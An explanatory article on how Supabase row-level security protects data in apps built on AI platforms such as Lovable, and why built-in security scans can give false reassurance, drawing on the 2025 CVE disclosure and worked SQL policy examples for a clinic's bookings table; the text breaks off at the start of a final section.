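# False reassurance from built-in security scans on AI app-building platforms

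## How AI-built apps store data and what protects it

AI app-building platforms such as Lovable, Replit, Bolt and Base44 turn a plain-language description into a working, hosted web app. Someone asks for a booking page for a clinic or a membership list for a club, and the platform writes the code, sets up a database and puts the app online. That person, the builder, often has no training in programming or security, yet the app may hold other people's names, phone numbers and medical details.

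In May 2025 a public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), described Lovable-made sites whose databases strangers could read and write. Lovable disputes the record, saying each customer is responsible for protecting their own app's data. Platforms have since added their own security scans. The protection in such an app is mostly in the database, which affects how much a builder can conclude from a scan that finds nothing.

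### From the browser to the database

In a more traditional web app, the page in the visitor's browser communicates only with a server that the app's owner controls. The server holds the database password, determines which data the visitor may see, and sends only that data. In many AI-built apps, the page instead queries a hosted database directly for much of its data. Supabase, a company that hosts databases running the open-source system PostgreSQL (Postgres), offers a service built around this pattern. Snap's *Securing your data*, a hosted copy of Supabase's documentation, notes that developers don't need to write their own backend services to pass queries and results back and forth. Apps built with Lovable use either its built-in backend, which includes a Postgres database, or a Supabase project that the builder owns.

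The page needs a key to query the database. The app sends the same key to every visitor's browser, where anyone can read it, so this public key cannot work as a password. Supabase calls it the publishable key (the older version is the "anon key") and intends it to be visible. A separate secret key gives full access to the data and must stay on a server.

Hiding data on the page therefore doesn't protect it. The database itself has to block access to data a visitor isn't allowed to see. Suppose the clinic's page shows each patient only their own appointments. If the page's code selects which ones to show, the database may have sent the whole appointment list to the browser. A visitor can also skip the page and query the database directly with the public key. Lovable's *Security best practices* warns that users can inspect, modify or bypass anything that runs in the browser, so browser code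 should never make security decisions.

### Row-level security and the clinic's bookings

Row-level security (RLS) is the Postgres feature that controls which rows of data each user may read or change. Each rule is called a policy. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to a filter that Postgres adds to every query. Even if a page requests all bookings, the database returns only the rows that pass the filter.

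A role, meaning a class of users, needs a grant before it can access a table at all, and Postgres checks this first. Supabase assigns signed-out visitors to the `anon` role and signed-in users to `authenticated`, and it used to give both roles full grants on every new table. Supabase's *Breaking change tables not exposed to data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) announced that new projects would stop giving these grants by default from 30 May 2026, and scheduled the same change for existing projects for 30 October. Tables that already exist keep their grants. The example below assumes that both roles have these grants.

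A small clinic's app might store appointments in a table called `bookings`. Each row holds one appointment, with the patient's user ID, name, phone number, the time, and the reason for the visit. Patients register with an email address and should see their own appointments. The table can be in any of five states.

With RLS off, Postgres does not restrict access by row, so anyone with the public key, which means anyone who has opened the site, can read, change or delete every booking. Postgres also ignores any policies written for a table while RLS is off, as PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains. Supabase now turns RLS on for tables that people create in its dashboard, but tables created by another tool or a script may start without it.

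With RLS on and no policy, the position reverses. Postgres falls back on refusing everything, so nobody gets a single row through the public key. The data is private and the app is broken. A patient who signs in sees an empty list, probably without an error message, because Postgres silently drops the rows that a reader may not see. Somebody now has to write a policy, and the quickest one that brings the list back is this:

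```sql
create policy "Read bookings"
on bookings for select
using ( true );
```

`select` means reading, and the brackets after `using` hold the test that each row must pass. Here every row passes. The policy names no role, so it applies to everyone, including visitors who have not signed in. Strangers can therefore read the clinic's data, as they could with RLS off, but they still cannot change it because the policy covers only reading.

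A more careful-looking version admits any signed-in user:

```sql
create policy "Signed-in users read bookings"
on bookings for select
to authenticated
using ( true );
```

A stranger without an account now gets nothing, but every patient can read every other patient's bookings. If the clinic lets anyone register, a stranger only has to fill in a sign-up form to read them too. Supabase also has an optional feature that signs visitors in anonymously. Those visitors count as `authenticated`, so they can read the bookings without filling in the form.

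The last version ties each row to its owner:

```sql
create policy "Patients read their own bookings"
on bookings for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = patient_id );
```

`auth.uid()` is a Supabase function that returns the ID of whoever is making the request. A row passes only if that ID matches the one in its `patient_id` column.

| State of the bookings table | Visitor who has not signed in can read | Signed-in patient can read | Patient's appointment list works |
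|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off | Every booking | Every booking | Yes |
| RLS on, no policy | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| RLS on, always-true rule | Every booking | Every booking | Yes |
| RLS on, any signed-in user | Nothing | Every booking | Yes |
| RLS on, owner only | Nothing | Their own bookings | Yes |

As the right-hand column shows, a builder who tests the app by using it can't tell the four working states apart if the page itself shows patients only their own appointments. The one state that does look wrong on screen doesn't leak any data.

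### Enabled, present and correct

"The bookings table has RLS" can mean that RLS is switched on, that the table has at least one rule, called a policy, or that its policies are correct. Policies are correct if together they let the people the clinic intends perform the operations it intends, and allow nothing else. A program can check the first two meanings in the database's settings. Checking the third requires comparing the policies with what the clinic wants, which those settings may not record.

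An always-true rule leaks data on `bookings`, but the same rule would be right for a table of opening hours, and Supabase's own guide uses one for a feed of public announcements. Official advice can obscure this difference. Supabase's *API Keys* describes the public key as safe in a browser if the developer has enabled RLS and "configured policies". The clinic with the always-true rule has done both, and its bookings are still exposed.

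IndiaNIC, a software agency that sells reviews of AI-written code, describes a case similar to the clinic's. It says it reviewed a healthcare scheduling product that had 41 tables with one policy each, and every policy was always true for both reading and writing. The team had treated the number of policies as a measure of protection. Rewriting the policies took four days, three of them spent working out who was supposed to own what, because nobody had written it down. This is a vendor's anecdote about an unnamed product, so it can't show how common the fault is, but it makes it plausible that the hard part of writing a correct policy is deciding what it should say.

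The owner-only rule is not enough for the whole clinic, because the receptionist needs to see everyone's appointments. The builder therefore adds a policy for staff, which creates two new risks. First, Postgres by default combines multiple policies with "or", so a row is visible if any one of them allows it. An always-true rule left over from an early draft therefore cancels the owner-only rule. Second, the staff policy may rely on `user_metadata`, a part of the user's profile. Supabase warns against this because signed-in users can edit that data themselves. A policy that checked it for the word "staff" would look strict, but any patient could satisfy it by editing their own profile.

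Supabase recommends testing each table's policies. The tests try to read, add, change and delete rows as the owner, as another signed-in user and as someone who has not signed in, and check that the database allows or refuses each attempt as it should. According to its guide, "Until the suite passes, you don't know whether the policies do what you intended." Writing these tests takes a fair amount of SQL, so a builder who chose a platform to avoid code is unlikely to do it by hand.

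### Separate rules for reading and writing

All the policies so far concern reading. Adding, changing and deleting rows each need a rule too, and the right rule often differs. A contact or booking form is the clearest case. Lovable sets up the tables behind such forms so that visitors can submit an entry but cannot read, change or delete one. If the clinic takes bookings from people with and without accounts, it needs a different rule for each group:

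```sql
create policy "Visitors request a booking"
on bookings for insert
to anon
with check ( patient_id is null );

create policy "Patients book for themselves"
on bookings for insert
to authenticated
with check ( (select auth.uid()) = patient_id );
```

`insert` means adding a row, and `with check` tests the new row before Postgres accepts it. The clinic's policy lets a visitor without an account leave a request that belongs to no patient, and lets a signed-in patient book only under their own ID. If the clinic had written `with check ( true )`, a stranger could file false appointments in a patient's name, even if they couldn't read any bookings.

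Both tests apply when a user changes a row. `using` picks out the existing rows the user may change, and `with check` limits what those rows may contain afterwards. If an update rule has no `with check`, Postgres applies the `using` test to the changed row as well, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY* and Supabase's guide. IndiaNIC's guide is therefore wrong to warn that such a rule leaves the changed row untested, though writing out both tests is still clearer.

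Data can leak even when the policies are correct. RLS works on whole rows, so anyone allowed to read a booking gets the phone number and the reason for the visit along with the time. This is a problem for a clinic that wants to show visitors which slots are taken, because opening the rows to everyone would also publish the patients' details. Postgres can restrict individual columns, but through grants, which are separate from policies. A developer could also use a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, but a view can leak data too because it ignores the underlying table's policies unless the developer configures it otherwise. Many of these apps also have some server-side code, for payments or for calls to outside services. Where that code uses the privileged database role, it bypasses RLS and has to check permissions itself.

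### What a scan can get wrong, and what its reader can

A built-in scan is a security check that the platform supplies and runs on the builder's app, often just before publication. A clean result is one that reports no problems, in words such as "passed" or "No issues found". The scan's coverage is the set of fault types it checks for. Its detection rate for a fault type is the share of real faults of that type that it reports. A false negative is a real fault that the scan does not report. False reassurance is confidence in an app's safety that a clean result produces but does not justify.

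A scan can leave the always-true rule on the clinic's `bookings` table unreported in two ways. If the scan is supposed to catch such rules and reports nothing, it has made an error. If it checks only whether RLS is on, it correctly reports that RLS is on for every table, even though the rule on `bookings` admits any signed-in user. A builder who concludes from this result that patients cannot read each other's appointments has drawn a wrong inference from an accurate scan. Both cases count as false negatives because a real fault went unreported, but they need different repairs. Better detection would fix only the first. For the second, the platform would have to widen the scan's coverage or tell the builder plainly what the scan left out.

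A scan can give false reassurance even when the app has no fault. A clinic with a correct owner-only rule gets the same clean result from the scan that checks only the switch. Its builder would be right to think the bookings are private, but the scan would give no grounds for that belief, because it would return the same result if a later edit replaced the rule with one that is always true.

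## The 2025 disclosure and the first built-in scan

On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Replit, was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned a LinkedIn profile into a personal web page. He changed one of the page's database requests, and the database returned the whole `users` table, with the email addresses of about 500 people. As Palmer explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, the table had no row-level security to limit what the key in the browser could fetch. He had first blamed the key itself, but it was public by design.

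Palmer posted about Linkable on X. By his account, Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and took the site down. The site later came back with a $2 fee. Palmer worked for Replit, which competes with Lovable for the same customers, and he named his employer in the first lines of the email he sent to Lovable the next day.

### A script and 1,645 homepages

Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, wanted to know whether Linkable was an isolated case. They turned to Lovable Launched, a showcase where Lovable (2025) invited builders to submit their apps for others to discover and vote for. According to Palmer, the showcase's own database had the same weakness, which let him and Low get the full list of apps.

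They then wrote a script that opened each app's homepage, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, and repeated each request, changing it to ask for all the data at that address. A database with suitable policies would normally refuse, or return only the rows that a stranger may see. The script finished on 21 March and flagged 303 endpoints (addresses that accept requests, often one per table) on 170 of the 1,645 apps, or 10.3%. Palmer and Low found names, phone numbers, payment details and subscriptions, along with keys for paid services such as Google's Gemini, which anyone who copies them can use to run up charges on the builder's account.

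The script loaded each app's homepage without signing in, so it tested only what that page requested. If the clinic's homepage shows opening hours and patients see their bookings on a page behind the login, the script would have tested the opening hours and missed the bookings, even if anyone could read them. It also couldn't have caught a policy that lets every patient read every other patient's bookings, because exploiting that policy takes an account. The survey tested only reading, so it wouldn't have detected whether strangers could add or change data. It therefore probably missed many exposed apps.

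Some of the 303 endpoints may not have had faulty policies. A table of opening hours, for example, should return every row to anyone who asks, and Palmer doesn't explain how he and Low told such tables apart from those that should have been private. He lists six of the flagged addresses as examples. Three are tables, named users, transactions and subscriptions. The other three are functions, small programs that run on the server or in the database, and judging by their names, they hand out keys or tokens. Giving a secret key to strangers is a leak, but policies don't control who may call a function, so a builder could write perfect policies and still have this problem. It seems safest to read the 303 as addresses that gave a stranger more than Palmer and Low thought they should.

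The 10.3% is also hard to generalize to other apps. Palmer doesn't report how many of the 1,645 had a database. Some were presumably plain pages with nothing to leak, so the share among apps that stored data would be higher. Builders had also submitted these apps themselves to a showcase, which Palmer presumed held polished projects. Those might be safer than the average Lovable app, but an app whose builder is looking for votes may well hold more people's data than an abandoned experiment.

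The survey came five weeks before Lovable released its first scan, so it can't show how well the scan worked. The survey does show that the problem affected more than one site.

### From the notice to the scan

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March with the numbers and a guess at the cause. He wrote that many users did not fully understand row-level security, and that Lovable's way of connecting apps to Supabase left data open when users failed to configure that security. Lovable confirmed receipt on 24 March. Palmer writes in his statement that the company sent no further reply, but his separate technical write-up lists a response on 15 April.

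On 14 April Daniel Asaria, a software engineer outside the survey (at Palantir, according to Palmer), reported the same weakness publicly on X. He wrote that he had got into several sites Lovable was featuring and, in 47 minutes, extracted personal debt amounts, home addresses, keys for outside services and "spicy prompts" that users had typed into an app. Tangermann's *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"* quotes Asaria calling the episode "a wake-up call". ("Vibe coding" commonly means making software by describing it to an AI.) The same day, Palmer's side sent Lovable and Supabase a formal notice, giving them 45 days before publication.

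Ten days later, on 24 April, Lovable (2025) released Lovable 2.0, which included a feature called Security Scan. The scan appeared when a builder clicked "publish" on an app connected to Supabase. Lovable called it "just the start" of its work on security. Product Hunt's *Lovable 2.0*, the launch text on a site where companies announce new products, was more specific, listing missing policies "or unintentionally exposed data" as problems the scan could detect. An always-true rule on the clinic's `bookings` table exposes data unintentionally, so a builder who had read the launch text could reasonably expect the scan to find it.

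Lovable made an even broader promise in a thread on X that April, telling users that a website they built with the service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", the news site Semafor reported in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025). In the same thread, Lovable acknowledged that a badly configured Supabase database can expose data, and it suggested a "human security review" for anything sensitive. It ended by promising to keep apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security". Someone who has just made a booking page for a clinic would find that promise much easier to act on than the warning.

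The 45 days ran out at the end of May, and CVE-2025-48757 went public on 29 May. GCVE (2025) gives the UTC date, 30 May. A CVE number identifies one entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. MITRE, the US nonprofit that assigned this number, rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's database entry, still has no independent government rating.

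The CVE covers Lovable only up to 15 April 2025, nine days before the scan came out, and its description doesn't mention the scan. The complaint about the scan comes from the statement Palmer published alongside the CVE, so the CVE number isn't official support for that complaint. The entry's change history shows that MITRE added Lovable's objection, that customers are responsible for their own data, only on 21 August, nearly three months after publication.

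### What Palmer said the scan checked

Palmer wrote that the scan "merely checks for the existence of any RLS policy, not its correctness" or its fit with the app's logic. He concluded that it gave "a false sense of security" because it missed the mistakes that expose data.

Many retellings have changed this claim. Albergotti, for example, wrote that the scan checked only whether Supabase's access controls were enabled. That is a different check, because a table can have row-level security enabled but no policies, or have policies that do nothing because row-level security is disabled. The table below shows the result each check, used alone, would give for the clinic's bookings.

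| State of the bookings table | Check: is RLS on? | Check: does a policy exist? | Can a stranger read the bookings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off, no policy | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| RLS off, owner-only policy written | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| RLS on, no policy | Passes | Fails | No |
| RLS on, always-true rule | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| RLS on, owner only | Passes | Passes | No |

The two checks disagree in the second and third rows. A scan that checked only for policies would pass a table left wide open because somebody forgot the switch, and would flag one that is closed. A scan that checked only the switch would get both right. The retelling therefore matters to anyone working out which faults the first scan would have caught, but it matters less for Palmer's main point, because neither check distinguishes the always-true rule from the owner-only rule. A builder with either rule would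 get a clean result.

Palmer may have started the confusion himself. In his technical write-up, he says Lovable's publishing step helps ensure that "RLS policies are enabled in all tables", which treats the two checks as one. He adds that this doesn't necessarily show whether the policies are sufficient, and advises builders to review them periodically even when the scanner reports no issues.

Palmer doesn't report testing the scan, for example by running it on an app with a known bad policy. He describes how the scan works without explaining how he found out. Lovable said in June that the scan was Supabase's Security Advisor, a separate checker that Lovable had built into its own product. The Advisor's rules, which the next section covers, are better evidence of what the scan could catch than Palmer's sentence or the retellings of it.

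Palmer's phrase "false sense of security" is also a claim about builders, and he supports this part even less. He names nobody who saw a clean result and published an exposed app because of it. He infers that builders will trust a result they shouldn't, because the scan can't recognise a bad policy and they don't know that. It seems plausible that people who chose a platform to avoid code wouldn't know this, but testing it would require studying how people read such results, and neither Palmer nor Lovable had published such a study.

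### Linkable in May

On 24 May, a month after the scan came out, Palmer tested Linkable again. The site now charged for its service, and Palmer says a Lovable employee was actively maintaining it. The data had moved to a different table. Row-level security appeared to work for requests from a signed-in user, but Palmer could still read everything and add a record without signing in. He marked his record as paid, which bypassed the site's payment system.

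Visitors could do more than signed-in users. Palmer didn't publish the site's policies, but with row-level security on, visitors have no access unless a policy grants it, so the database table probably had a strict rule for signed-in users and a loose one for visitors. A developer might write the loose rule to let people try the site before they create an account. If this is what happened, the database table had row-level security on and at least one policy, and it would have passed both of the checks in the table above.

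That would make Linkable a good illustration of Palmer's criticism, but it isn't proof. Nobody has published a scan result for the site. At least three different histories fit what Palmer found:

- The scan never examined this version of the site. It appeared when someone clicked "publish", and Linkable's maintainer may not have published a new version after 24 April.
- The scan reported the fault, and the maintainer published anyway or meant to fix it later.
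- The scan reported nothing, and the maintainer took this to mean that the data was safe.

Only the third history involves false reassurance. In the second, the scan would have worked and a person would have ignored it. There is some evidence for the first. A copy of Lovable's changelog that runs to 24 May 2025 lists Linkable among the company's releases for 28 March, and two of the records Palmer published from his May test are dated 1 April. If he didn't change the dates when he removed the personal details, the table may well have been in use three weeks before the scan existed.

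Linkable is also unusual in another way. Lovable had received a warning about this particular site in March, and one of its own employees maintained it, so the person in charge was not an untrained builder relying only on a scan. The retest shows that a site could fail badly a month after the scan's release, even with a maintainer inside the company and a specific warning. It also shows why checking a site only as a signed-in user isn't enough. A maintainer who fixed the rules and then signed in to look would have seen a site that seemed protected.

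### Lovable's replies

Lovable responded on X the day the CVE appeared. It claimed to be "significantly better at building secure apps than a few months ago" and conceded that "we're not yet where we want to be in terms of security". In these statements, as Tangermann and Albergotti report them, Lovable did not address what the scan checked.

The chief executives argued more openly about motive. Amjad Masad of Replit criticised Lovable on X, and Anton Osika of Lovable replied that Replit had fallen behind a smaller competitor, had copied its security work four weeks later and was now "bashing" it. Masad told Albergotti in a statement that novice developers can't be expected to audit low-level security settings, and that a tool which makes publishing easy should also make accidental exposure hard. Replit had a commercial interest in this argument, and by 27 June Replit (2025) was announcing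 improvements to its own Security Scanner.

The rivalry is a reason to look hard at Palmer's choice of target, since he and Low surveyed a competitor's apps and published no equivalent figure for Replit's. Their survey therefore can't show that Lovable was worse than other platforms. But Asaria independently reported the same basic finding, that strangers could read data from many Lovable apps. Lovable later had an objection added to the CVE about who bears responsibility, but it did not deny there that the databases were readable.

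Palmer's claim about the scan had weaker support at first because it came from a competitor who showed no test, but Lovable itself gave it some support within two weeks. On 4 June, Lovable added an AI-powered "Security review" that builders could start before publishing. Five days later, Lovable's *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025) explained that the review was needed because the scan catches many issues, "but sometimes incorrect database security setups slip through". The new reviewer would examine the whole app, including database rules, secret keys left in the code and unprotected server functions. Lovable said the reviewer understands how a specific app should work, which is close to what Palmer had said the scan lacked. The company also said it could not guarantee complete security, though the reviewer "should catch the most common problems".

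The concession is credible, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, but it is vague. Lovable didn't say which faulty setups the scan missed, or how often. It also didn't say whether the scan checked for those faults and missed them or never checked for them, so the clinic's builder couldn't tell whether a clean result was any evidence against an always-true rule on `bookings`.

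Lovable made the concession in a blog post six and a half weeks after the scan's release, and a builder who had published an app in April or May would have had no particular reason to read it. By August the company had moved on to "Security Checker 2.0", a major upgrade to its security checks that Andriushchenko (2025) introduced in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*.

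## What the scans inspect and why rules alone cannot judge correctness

Lovable built Supabase's Security Advisor into its product as the first Security Scan. The Advisor works from a published list of rules. It runs Splinter, an open-source linter for Postgres, as Supabase explains in a review of its security work in 2025. A linter compares code or settings with a list of known bad patterns. Each Splinter rule is a database query that searches Postgres's own records of tables, policies and grants, and returns a row for every fault it finds. If no query returns a row, the result is clean. *Advisors*, Supabase's guide to the rules, calls the findings deterministic, meaning the same settings always give the same findings.

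Anyone can therefore work out from the rules what the Advisor would report about the clinic's bookings. One copy of the rules, *splinter.sql*, dates from 5 June 2024, more than ten months before Lovable released its scan.

### The Advisor's rules on the clinic's bookings

Three rules in the 2024 copy concern whether RLS and policies are in place at all.

Rule 0013 reports an error when a table has RLS off, the API exposes it, and visitors or signed-in users hold a grant to read it. The clinic's `bookings` table with RLS off meets all three conditions. The query has a small gap because it checks only for a grant to read. If the clinic had left RLS off and let visitors add rows but not read them, strangers could fill the table with false requests without triggering this rule.

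Rule 0007 flags tables that have a policy but have RLS turned off, so Postgres ignores the policy. In June 2024 this also counted as an error. By September 2026 Supabase had lowered it to "info", the mildest of its three levels. This would make little difference to the clinic, since rule 0013 still reports the open table as an error.

Rule 0008 issues an info-level finding when a table has RLS on but no policy. For `bookings`, this is the private but broken state. Supabase notes that some developers lock a table this way on purpose, and recommends adding a `using (false)` policy to make that explicit. The query checks only whether the table has any policy, so an always-true policy clears the finding just as an owner-only one does.

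The table below shows the RLS findings for each state of `bookings` under the June 2024 rules and under the rules as Supabase described them in September 2026.

| State of the bookings table | June 2024 rules | September 2026 rules, as described | Who can read every booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off, no policy | Error | Two errors | Anyone |
| RLS off, owner-only policy written | Two errors | Two errors, one info | Anyone |
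| RLS on, no policy | Info | Info | Nobody |
| RLS on, always-true rule | Nothing | Warning | Anyone |
| RLS on, any signed-in user | Nothing | Warning | Every patient |
| RLS on, owner only | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

Under the 2024 rules, the scan reports no problems with the always-true rule, the owner-only rule, or the rule that admits every patient. Among the states with RLS on, it flags only the table with no policy, which nobody can read.

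Some of the 2024 rules did examine what a policy contained. Rule 0015 searched the text of each policy for `user_metadata`, the profile data that users can edit themselves, and reported an error if it found any. It would have caught the staff policy that any patient could satisfy by editing their own profile. But because the rule searched only the policy's text, it would have missed the same test in a separate function that the policy called.

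Rule 0010 reports an error for views that bypass the policies of the underlying table, whatever columns the view contains. The clinic might use such a view deliberately, to show visitors only which times are taken. If the builder applies the recommended fix, the view will follow the policies on `bookings`, and visitors will no longer see which times are taken.

A forgotten draft policy, such as an always-true policy left beside the owner-only one, is a harder case. Rule 0006 fires here because it reports any table where several policies cover the same role and operation, but it also fires on a correct pair, such as one policy for patients and one for the receptionist. The 2024 copy also lists the rule under performance, since each extra policy slows queries. Supabase has a separate Performance Advisor for those rules, and Lovable named only the Security Advisor as the basis of its scan, so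 the scan probably left out the finding that might have led someone to the forgotten draft.

### What the April 2025 scan could have caught

If Lovable ran the security rules unchanged, and Supabase had not added to them since June 2024, the first scan would have reported disabled RLS, policies that had no effect, tables with no policies, the `user_metadata` mistake, and the view. It would not have flagged the always-true rule.

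Palmer and Albergotti each described one of the Advisor's several rules. Palmer's "existence of any RLS policy" matches rule 0008, and Albergotti's account of a check on whether access controls were enabled matches rule 0013. Because the Advisor had both rules, the scan should have caught a policy written without RLS switched on, which a check for policies alone would miss. Palmer understated the scan in that respect, but the 2024 copy supports him on the always-true rule.

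Supabase later added a rule for always-true policies, 0024, but the date is uncertain. The rule is absent from the June 2024 copy and present in the September 2026 guide. In its 2025 review, Supabase listed "policies that could be more restrictive" and exposed sensitive columns among the patterns the Advisor looks for. These sound like rules 0024 and 0023, so both probably existed by then. Lovable's scan came out on 24 April 2025, when rule 0024 may not have existed yet.

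There is some indirect evidence on whether the new rule came before or after the April scan. In June 2025 Lovable said it had added the Advisor to prevent dangers including "overly broad permissions", which might mean that the Advisor already looked for them. But the older rules on views and `user_metadata` would also fit that phrase. Lovable conceded in the same post that some incorrect setups slipped through, and Palmer had complained of exactly this fault. More likely than not, the April scan had no rule for always-true policies, but settling the question would require a dated history of the rule.

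The 2024 copy of the rules also has no rule about who may call a function, which matters because Palmer's survey had flagged functions as well as tables. Supabase has since added two rules that report database functions that bypass RLS and that visitors or signed-in users can call. A query inside the database still can't examine server code that runs outside it, where many apps keep their payment code and calls to outside services.

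The table above lists a warning from the newer rule 0024 in both always-true states because Supabase's guide uses a read policy for signed-in users as its worked example. The actual query may be narrower than the guide's description. The guide is also doubtful in at least one detail, since it lists an update policy without a `with check` clause as always true, although Postgres applies the `using` test to the changed row in that case. Running the Advisor on a test table with an always-true read policy would show whether rule 0024 catches it.

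### From the AI reviewer to the 15-second scan

In June 2025, Lovable added an AI reviewer that could look for faults no database rule covers, such as a page that runs code a visitor typed into a form. From then on, Lovable had both a fast check for fixed patterns and a slower review by a language model. It matters to builders which of the two runs automatically.

*How Lovable protects your apps automatically* (Lovable, 2026) announced a faster security scan, which became the default on 1 June 2026. It runs in the background for about 10 to 15 seconds when a builder publishes, and it replaced a scan of several minutes as the standard check before publication. The new scan passes the app, returns warnings, or flags critical issues, and workspace administrators can make critical issues block publication. Lovable promised "same protection for the most common issues", which leaves unclear whether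 less common issues get the same protection as before.

Lovable said plainly that the short scan "doesn't analyze your application code for logic flaws", which it left to a deep scan of two to four minutes. The company recommended but did not require the deep scan for anyone preparing to launch publicly or handling sensitive data. The clinic meets both conditions, and its builder could tell that without knowing anything about databases. But in the same announcement, Lovable told people building alone that they didn't need to know what RLS policies are, because a basic scan would run every time they published and fix what it could. A builder who stopped reading there would have no reason to start the deep scan.

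By November 2026 the two were called the Quick scan and the Deep scan, and the deep one usually took 3 to 13 minutes. In one part of its guide, Lovable described the Quick scan as checking "your code and your live database configuration". In another, it listed what the scan looked for: database access rules, packages with known vulnerabilities, and an MCP server that anyone could use. (Packages are other people's code that the app depends on. An MCP server lets AI assistants use the app's functions.) None of these checks involves reviewing the code that the platform wrote for the app, though a builder who saw only the first description could easily think the scan did so.

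### What Lovable's checks cover now

As of December 2026, Lovable calls its scans automatic checks and advanced checks, and the division is easier to follow. It says the automatic checks flag a table without row-level security or "a rule that lets everyone in", but do not cover weaknesses in the app's own code. The advanced checks read all of the code. Both are free, so builders who skip the advanced checks do so because of the wait or because they don't know the checks matter.

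| Fault type | Automatic checks, before publishing | Advanced checks, on request or on a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Table without RLS | Yes | Repeated if out of date |
| Policy that lets everyone in | Yes | Repeated if out of date |
| Package with a known critical vulnerability | Yes, with some exceptions | Repeated if out of date |
| MCP server open without sign-in | Yes | Repeated if out of date |
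| Server code that ignores the database's ownership rules | No | Yes |
| Admin action open to any signed-in user | No | Yes |
| Secret key left in the code | No | Yes |
| Unsafe handling of what visitors type | No | Yes |
| Flaws in payments or paid features | No | Yes |

The table has no row for an important case, a policy that admits every signed-in user. The clinic's policy does this, so every patient can read every booking, but people without an account can't. Lovable doesn't define "everyone". The term clearly covers a policy that admits any visitor, but the automatic checks might or might not report the clinic's. The advanced checks look for data that the wrong people can read, so they should report this policy if the reviewer understands who is supposed to have access.

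Everything in the table is a static check. Lovable's checks read code and settings, but they don't sign in as one patient and try to fetch another patient's booking. Workspaces can connect two outside products, Wiz and Aikido. Wiz is also a static security scanner, and it looks for vulnerable packages and risky code. Aikido runs dynamic tests, in which AI agents attack the running app, but somebody has to start each test and Aikido charges for it.

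Lovable limits scheduled scans to its Enterprise plans. Builders on other plans have to start the advanced checks themselves, with one exception. If an app's MCP server lets people in without signing in, Lovable starts the checks automatically when that connection changes or the builder publishes it, at most once a day. A booking app without such a server doesn't trigger automatic advanced checks, even if it stores patients' phone numbers.

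The table applies only to Lovable. Replit has its own Security Scanner, and a builder on Replit, Bolt, Base44 or v0 would need that platform's list of checks before drawing conclusions from a clean result.

### The same policy on a noticeboard

Adding more rules would close some of these gaps. It wouldn't close all of them, because the same policy can be right in one app and wrong in another. Suppose a housing association has an app where residents sign in to read announcements:

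```sql
create policy "Signed-in users can read"
on notices for select
to authenticated
using ( true );

create policy "Signed-in users can read"
on bookings for select
to authenticated
using ( true );
```

The two policies are identical except for the table name. The policy on `notices` is correct because every resident should see every notice, but the policy on `bookings` lets the clinic's patients see each other's bookings. A rule that checks only the policy and the RLS setting has to treat both the same way, so it will either flag the correct policy or miss the exposed bookings.

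Supabase offers `to authenticated using ( true )` in its guide to row-level security (RLS) as a model policy for profiles that only signed-in users should see. In its guide to the Advisor, it says the same clause "defeats the purpose of RLS" on a table called `user_data`. Both pieces of advice are sound because the tables hold different things.

Whoever writes the rule must therefore choose between risking false alarms and missing real leaks. Supabase chose to warn, and lists blog posts and product catalogues as cases where the warning may be a false alarm. React Doctor, another linter, has a rule called *supabase rls policy risk* that flags always-true policies for adding, changing or deleting data, but deliberately passes a policy that openly grants everyone the right to read. A professional developer can dismiss Supabase's false alarm in a few seconds, but the housing association's builder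 may be unable to tell that it is false, and might respond by blocking residents from reading the noticeboard. React Doctor's rule would not raise that false alarm, but it would also miss the clinic's leak.

This argument doesn't apply to every fault. A policy that relies on data users can edit is wrong whether the app is for a clinic or a noticeboard, so a fixed rule can flag it regardless of what the app is for. The same is nearly true of a table with RLS off and full grants, since hardly any app should let strangers delete its data. Fixed rules work well on faults like these, but they can't determine which people should see which rows, because that depends on what the clinic wants.

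A rule could also guess the purpose from column names. Supabase's rule 0023 already does this, using a list of names that suggest sensitive data, including `patient_id` and `diagnosis`. But it fires only when RLS is off. If the clinic's developer turns RLS on and adds an always-true policy, the error about medical data disappears, leaving at most a general warning about the policy, even though strangers can still read the column. Supabase could flag the clinic but not the noticeboard by combining the two tests and reporting an error when an always-true read policy covers a table with a sensitive column.

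It would still be a guess. If the clinic had called the column `user_id`, nothing in the table would match, because the documented list doesn't include names, phone numbers or a reason for a visit. It also omits email addresses, which Palmer found in Linkable's table.

### Whether an AI reviewer can work out the purpose

An AI reviewer can use evidence that a fixed rule cannot. The clinic's page may contain code that selects only the signed-in patient's appointments. Its heading reads "My appointments", and the receptionist has a separate screen. A language model could infer from this that patients should see only their own bookings, detect that the database lets them read everyone's, and report the mismatch. Lovable's advanced checks make similar comparisons. They test whether the server code follows the same ownership rules as the database, and whether an admin action checks the user's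 role or only that the user has signed in.

A check that looks only at policies cannot judge whether they are correct, because it cannot tell what the app is meant to do. This objection is much weaker against a reviewer that reads the whole app, which usually contains some evidence of its purpose.

The reviewer can, though, directly test whether the parts of the app agree with each other. But parts that agree can still be wrong if they all contain the same mistake, and on these platforms the same AI typically writes the page and the policies from the same request. Suppose the builder asked for "a calendar where patients can see what's booked". The platform might produce a page that shows each appointment with the patient's name, and a policy that lets every signed-in user read the table. The page and the policy match, but the clinic never wanted patients to see each other's names. The builder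 didn't say so, and nothing in the app records it. A careful reviewer might still object because medical appointments are generally private. It would have less reason to object to the same design for a yoga studio, where one owner might want members to see who else is coming to a class and another might not.

In IndiaNIC's anecdote about the scheduling product, most of the repair time went on establishing ownership, which nobody had written down. A model could read the code faster than a person, but it would also have lacked that information.

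The builder has to supply the missing information, and Lovable lets them write notes about the app in a feature called security memory. Both the scanner and the AI that writes the code consult these notes. Any clinic could write "Patients must never see each other's bookings" without using SQL. The reviewer can then compare the policies with a stated purpose, though only tests can show how often it finds the fault.

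### Six ways to a clean result

A builder who gets no findings from a scan could be in any of these positions:

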